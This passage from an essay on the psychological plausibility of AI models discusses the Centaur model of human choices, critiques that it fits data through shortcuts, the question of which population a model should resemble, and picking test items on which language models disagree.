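Psychologists can make a weaker assumption than the one Buller seems to require. Sternberg needed only that comparing two digits took roughly the same time on each trial for the same person. It wouldn't matter if a different species, or a computer, compared digits in another way. But even this is an assumption about how the brain works, and response-time data alone can't establish it, because the data are interpretable only if the assumption is true.

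Buller also rejects the suggestion that researchers should prefer the more efficient program. Sternberg's participants appeared to search the whole list even after finding a match, so people don't always use the most efficient method. This also weakens Anderson's appeal to efficiency, though less than it seems to, because a search that compares all items at once could produce the same response times.

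Researchers can read a language model's internal states and change them to see what follows, so they do not have to guess from its answers which program it runs. Brain recordings have not yet removed the need to guess about people, partly because weighted combinations of two very different models' internal values can fit the same recordings.

### When a good fit is cheap

Anderson and Buller worried about rival models that fit equally well. A more ordinary problem is that a model may fit well without capturing anything of interest. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler made this point about psychological theories in 2000. They argued that to judge how strongly a good fit supports a theory, a reader has to know which results the theory would have ruled out, how precise the data are, and whether the theory would have fitted other results that could plausibly have occurred.

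Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give an example. A participant chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. After trial 50 the two swap without warning. People notice after a few losses and change over. Suppose that someone picks the first option 55 times and the second 45 times, and that a researcher tries to predict them with a rule that gives a probability of 0.95 to whatever they chose last time. The usual score for such predictions is

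NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln p(the choice the person made)

where T is the number of trials. It is the average surprisal of the person's choices, with natural logarithms instead of base 2, and lower is better. The rule is right about 98 repeats and wrong about one switch, so over 99 trials its score is 0.08. Tossing a coin would score 0.69.

The rule ignores rewards, which are the point of the experiment. If it makes its own choices instead of predicting someone else's, it switches options about once every 20 trials, whichever option is being rewarded. Namazova and colleagues therefore separate *predictive* performance, in which a model sees a person's earlier choices and guesses the next one, from *generative* performance, in which it produces a whole session alone.

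### Centaur

The largest test of how much successful prediction shows is Centaur, the language model that the earlier critics compared with an imaginary demon. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 experiments as text, turning each participant's session into a transcript of what they saw and chose. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the transcripts, scoring only its predictions of people's choices. The parameters they added amount to 0.15 percent of the model's parameters.

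They tested Centaur on participants it had never seen and on experiments that differed more and more from its training data. These are the NLL scores:

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Known task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

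A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to what a person did, against 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment, and its uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the psychologists' models because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameter values to all participants. Namazova and colleagues point out that psychologists usually fit these models to each participant separately.

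In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu asked whether Centaur was using the same information as the participants. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks that Centaur fits best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in which garden, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to answer J every time, or removed everything except the string of key presses.

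Centaur's fit worsened in all three conditions, so it does use the text. But it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks without instructions, and even with the misleading instruction. With only the key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial regularities, such as a tendency to repeat a choice.

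The result with only key presses is the most damaging, because it shows how much of a good score can come from habit. The other two are weaker. Without the instructions, the transcript still includes what each choice earned, which is enough to work out much of the task. And if the participant keeps pressing I, that is good evidence that they are not following an instruction to press J, so a model meant to predict them has reason to ignore that instruction.

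*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) makes the accusation more precise by splitting each transcript into instructions, stimuli, feedback and earlier choices. The strongest version is that earlier choices contain all the available information about the next one. A subtler version is that the model gets the answer from the transcript's layout without using the meaning of the sentences. To test the subtler version, researchers have to hide the content and keep the layout, which neither earlier critique did. *Small Foundation Models* does this for 32 experiments. The earlier critiques, one by Xie and Zhu and the other by Liu and Ding, covered four experiments each.

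Even a model that uses only earlier choices may be capturing something psychological. As *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) points out, people may repeat a choice because it was rewarded or simply because they tend to repeat choices. A prediction that they will repeat it is correct in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show which explanation is true.

### Centaur on its own

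Binz and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism and had Centaur produce whole sessions on its own. In the horizon task, people choose between two options with either one or six free choices left, and they explore more when they have six. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree.

Namazova and colleagues got a different result on the same task. Centaur's behavior did not change with the number of choices left, and the task is designed to measure that change. The two teams looked at different statistics, and a model can earn as much as people do on average without adapting as they do. That doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Binz and colleagues also measured exploration.

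In the task where the options swap after trial 50, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama but adapted less well when it played alone. Some simulated participants kept choosing the same option to the end. A weakness of the comparison is that the "participant" to be predicted was a simple learning formula, not a person. The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and then notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this test and made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by failing to keep using a correct one.

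Other critics looked for behavior that no person could produce and found that Centaur recalls more digits than people can and responds at superhuman speed, according to a news story in Science (2025). *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that even if it had behaved like a person in such tests, psychologists would not have learned why people behave as they do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching outputs can't show whether a system thinks, so Centaur's makers need to justify treating the match as a sign of cognition.

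*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, since the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. Binz and colleagues report that, in a guessing game, Centaur predicted human players' moves 64 percent of the time and an artificial player's only 35 percent of the time. This shows what Centaur had learned, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the same network might have predicted the artificial player instead if it had trained on that player's moves.

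Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, do not seem to have published a reply to Liu and Ding's study, and they had not answered questions about it when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Their paper leaves the step from Centaur to a unified theory of the mind to future research. Most of the 160 experiments are about learning and decisions, and the paper lists the psychology of language among the areas still to be added. Centaur is therefore poor evidence about word meaning either way. It is relevant here because it shows that a very good fit can fall far short of an explanation.

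### Which people a model should resemble

How human a model looks depends on which people it is compared with. LSA matched the vocabulary scores of foreign applicants to American colleges, but it would have been a much worse match for adults who grew up speaking English. Similarly, a model that calls a whale a fish may be a good model of a small child but is a bad model of a marine biologist.

The standard for a model depends on the skill of the people it is compared with, even when they are all adult native speakers. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues pointed out in *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments* (2022) that GLUE and similar tests reward agreement with linguists. Ordinary people ranked only 20th on GLUE's leaderboard at the time. A model could lose marks on GLUE for understanding a sentence as most speakers do.

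Languages also divide up meaning differently, although within limits. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) gives words like *many* and *few* as an example. If many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work. With *few* the inference is reversed, so if few ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy bike to work. Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed in 1981 that every simple word of this kind, in every language, supports one of these two inferences or combines meanings that do. If they are right, no language has a simple word for "an even number of", which supports neither. Limits like this provide a standard that doesn't depend on the choice of language. A model that got the inference wrong for *many* would be implausible for speakers of any language, while a model whose color words follow English might be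 plausible only for English speakers.

Shah and Varma observe that most studies compare a finished model with adults. Few test whether the model resembled younger and then older children as it trained, partly because developers seldom release copies saved along the way. Even when a study finds that a model followed a child-like path, the order of the training texts may have produced that path.

People of the same age and language differ, and a model trained on text from many people doesn't correspond to any one of them. But it could reproduce the range of differences among them. In one task that Binz and colleagues simulated with their model Centaur, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, others reason about how the task works, and the rest combine the two strategies. Centaur's simulated participants varied in the same way. A model that always mixed the strategies in the average proportion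 would have matched the group mean but misrepresented most individuals.

A stricter test is whether a model can predict the same person's behavior in more than one task. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict how someone will behave in one task from their behavior in another. In each of four comparisons, its prediction error was lowest when it had the participant's real record from the other task. Shuffling those records raised the error by only 0.006 to 0.068, from a baseline between about 0.8 and 1.1. So people carry some habits from task to task, but these improved the model's predictions only slightly. Shah and Varma note that almost nobody checks a related pattern that intelligence researchers rely on, the correlations between people's scores on different kinds of test.

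Comparison is still worthwhile, but a claim that a model's representations are psychologically plausible is incomplete until the researcher says for whom. Binz and colleagues admit that their participants come mostly from rich Western countries, and that their transcripts leave out age and personality. The same is true of many of the ratings and reading times that researchers compare with language models.

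### Prediction, mechanism and possibility

How much all this matters depends on what a researcher wants from a model. Shah and Varma (2025) want prediction. They argue that a model that has predicted people's behavior well on several tasks deserves some confidence on the next one, and that researchers could then use it to find new hypotheses, much as drug developers use computer models to find candidate drugs. Anderson's proof doesn't undermine this aim, because equivalent models make the same predictions, but a fit that is too easy to achieve does, as Centaur's failure to switch options shows.

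In an example from Binz and colleagues, participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of varying reliability. An AI model, DeepSeek-R1, read the transcripts and suggested a strategy in which people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert in a tie. As a formal model, this strategy fit the choices better than the three that the original researchers had considered. Its AIC, a measure of misfit that penalizes extra adjustable settings, was 181.7. Centaur's was 72.5, so people's choices must contain some regularity that the strategy missed.

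The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the strategy hadn't. In all of them, a person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a better expert liked it. A model that weighs both considerations scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read its assumptions. The researchers designed it after looking at the choices it had to fit, so it needs a test on new people. Still, finding the choices a strategy misses is a good use for a model that nobody takes to be a theory.

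Others want a model's parts to correspond to parts of the mind or brain. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) call this a "how-actually" explanation and adopt two requirements for it from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins. The model must take in the same kind of input as people and broadly predict their behavior, and its internal workings must correspond to human neural mechanisms at a suitable level of detail. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current language models meet neither requirement well enough.

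The second requirement again depends on which recodings, Anderson's f, count as a correspondence. If every recoding counts, nearly every model passes, and if none does, no model can pass, since even two people's brains differ. A sensible limit would be to allow only the recodings needed to match one person's brain with another's. A model would then count as human-like if it differed from a person no more than people differ from one another.

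The least demanding aim is to show that something is possible. Suzuki and Sugawara illustrate this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of token on a grid and moved them until each had a modest share of neighbors, say a third, of its own kind, and the grid became segregated. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't resemble any real city or show how one became segregated.

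A language model can be evidence against a claim about how people learn language even if it doesn't resemble a brain. After training only on encyclopedia text, LSA could pick out synonyms, which counts against the claim that learning which words are close in meaning requires seeing or touching things. But the model has to meet the conditions of the claim. A model trained on trillions of words can't refute a claim about what a child learns from ten million. The BabyLM models are trained on far less text, so they are better evidence about such claims, including where they fail.

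Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik use models for a similar purpose, to ask why all languages share certain limits on meaning. One possible reason is that words like *many* are easier to learn than a word for "an even number of" would be, and they test this by training models on both kinds. They describe such results as clarifying possible causes. Because the models are simplified, one has to check that an explanation still holds when the simplifying assumptions are relaxed.

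Suzuki and Sugawara think much of the argument about language models comes from confusing these aims. Some linguists dismiss the models because they don't reveal human mechanisms, and others treat accurate prediction as if it revealed those mechanisms. Lake and Murphy ask for a model that works in a way plausibly similar to people. Their request lies somewhere between possibility and mechanism, which helps explain why they could not name a threshold.

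### Choosing items on which models disagree

Even if researchers can't prove a model right, they can make it easier to find out if it is wrong. Golan and colleagues did this with nine language models, from simple counts of two-word sequences to BERT and GPT-2. They asked 100 native English speakers which of two sentences they were more likely to come across.

The researchers first used 90 random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit. All nine models predicted people's choices better than chance, and none was significantly better than another. None fell significantly below the noise ceiling, which the researchers estimated by predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of nine others. From these results, a reader might have concluded that a program that counts word pairs is as human-like as GPT-2.

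The random pairs were simply too easy to agree on. Any two models preferred the same sentence in 84.5 percent of them on average, so only about 14 of the 90 pairs could tell the two apart. Suppose that people side with model A on 70 percent of the pairs where it disagrees with model B. Over all the pairs, A's lead is only

0.155 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.06

while on the disputed pairs alone it is 0.40.

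Golan and colleagues therefore searched Reddit for sentence pairs on which two models strongly disagreed, ten for each of the 36 pairings of models. On these pairs, GPT-2 and RoBERTa now predicted people's choices best and the two-word counts worst, and six of the nine models fell significantly below the noise ceiling. In one pair, GPT-2 scored a sentence about Vernon Roche, a video-game character, above "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

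They also generated new sentences with a program that started from a real one, such as "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", and replaced words to make it less probable under one model but at least as probable under another. Lowering the probability under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". On such pairs the weakest models did worse than chance, and every model except GPT-2 was significantly below the ceiling. Even GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to a sentence that all ten people found more likely.

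The search tests models more harshly than people, because nobody searches for sentences that make people behave strangely. It also compares judgments of how likely a sentence is, which depend on grammar and topic as well as on meaning. But the same approach could use similarity ratings or odd-one-out choices. A researcher would look for trios of animals on which two models choose differently and show those to people. Asking whether a model puts *dog* nearer to *cat* than to *saw* would not distinguish the models, because they all agree. In the task where the payoffs swap, the few trials after the swap are similarly useful, because the habit of repeating and the ability to learn predict different choices there and almost nowhere else.

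Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all make, and models trained on much the same text share many mistakes. It also can't distinguish a model from a recoded version of itself, because the two agree about every pair of words. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. Doubling the first coordinate gives (2, 0) and (1.6, 0.6), which also score 0.8 if the cosine is adjusted to halve that coordinate first.
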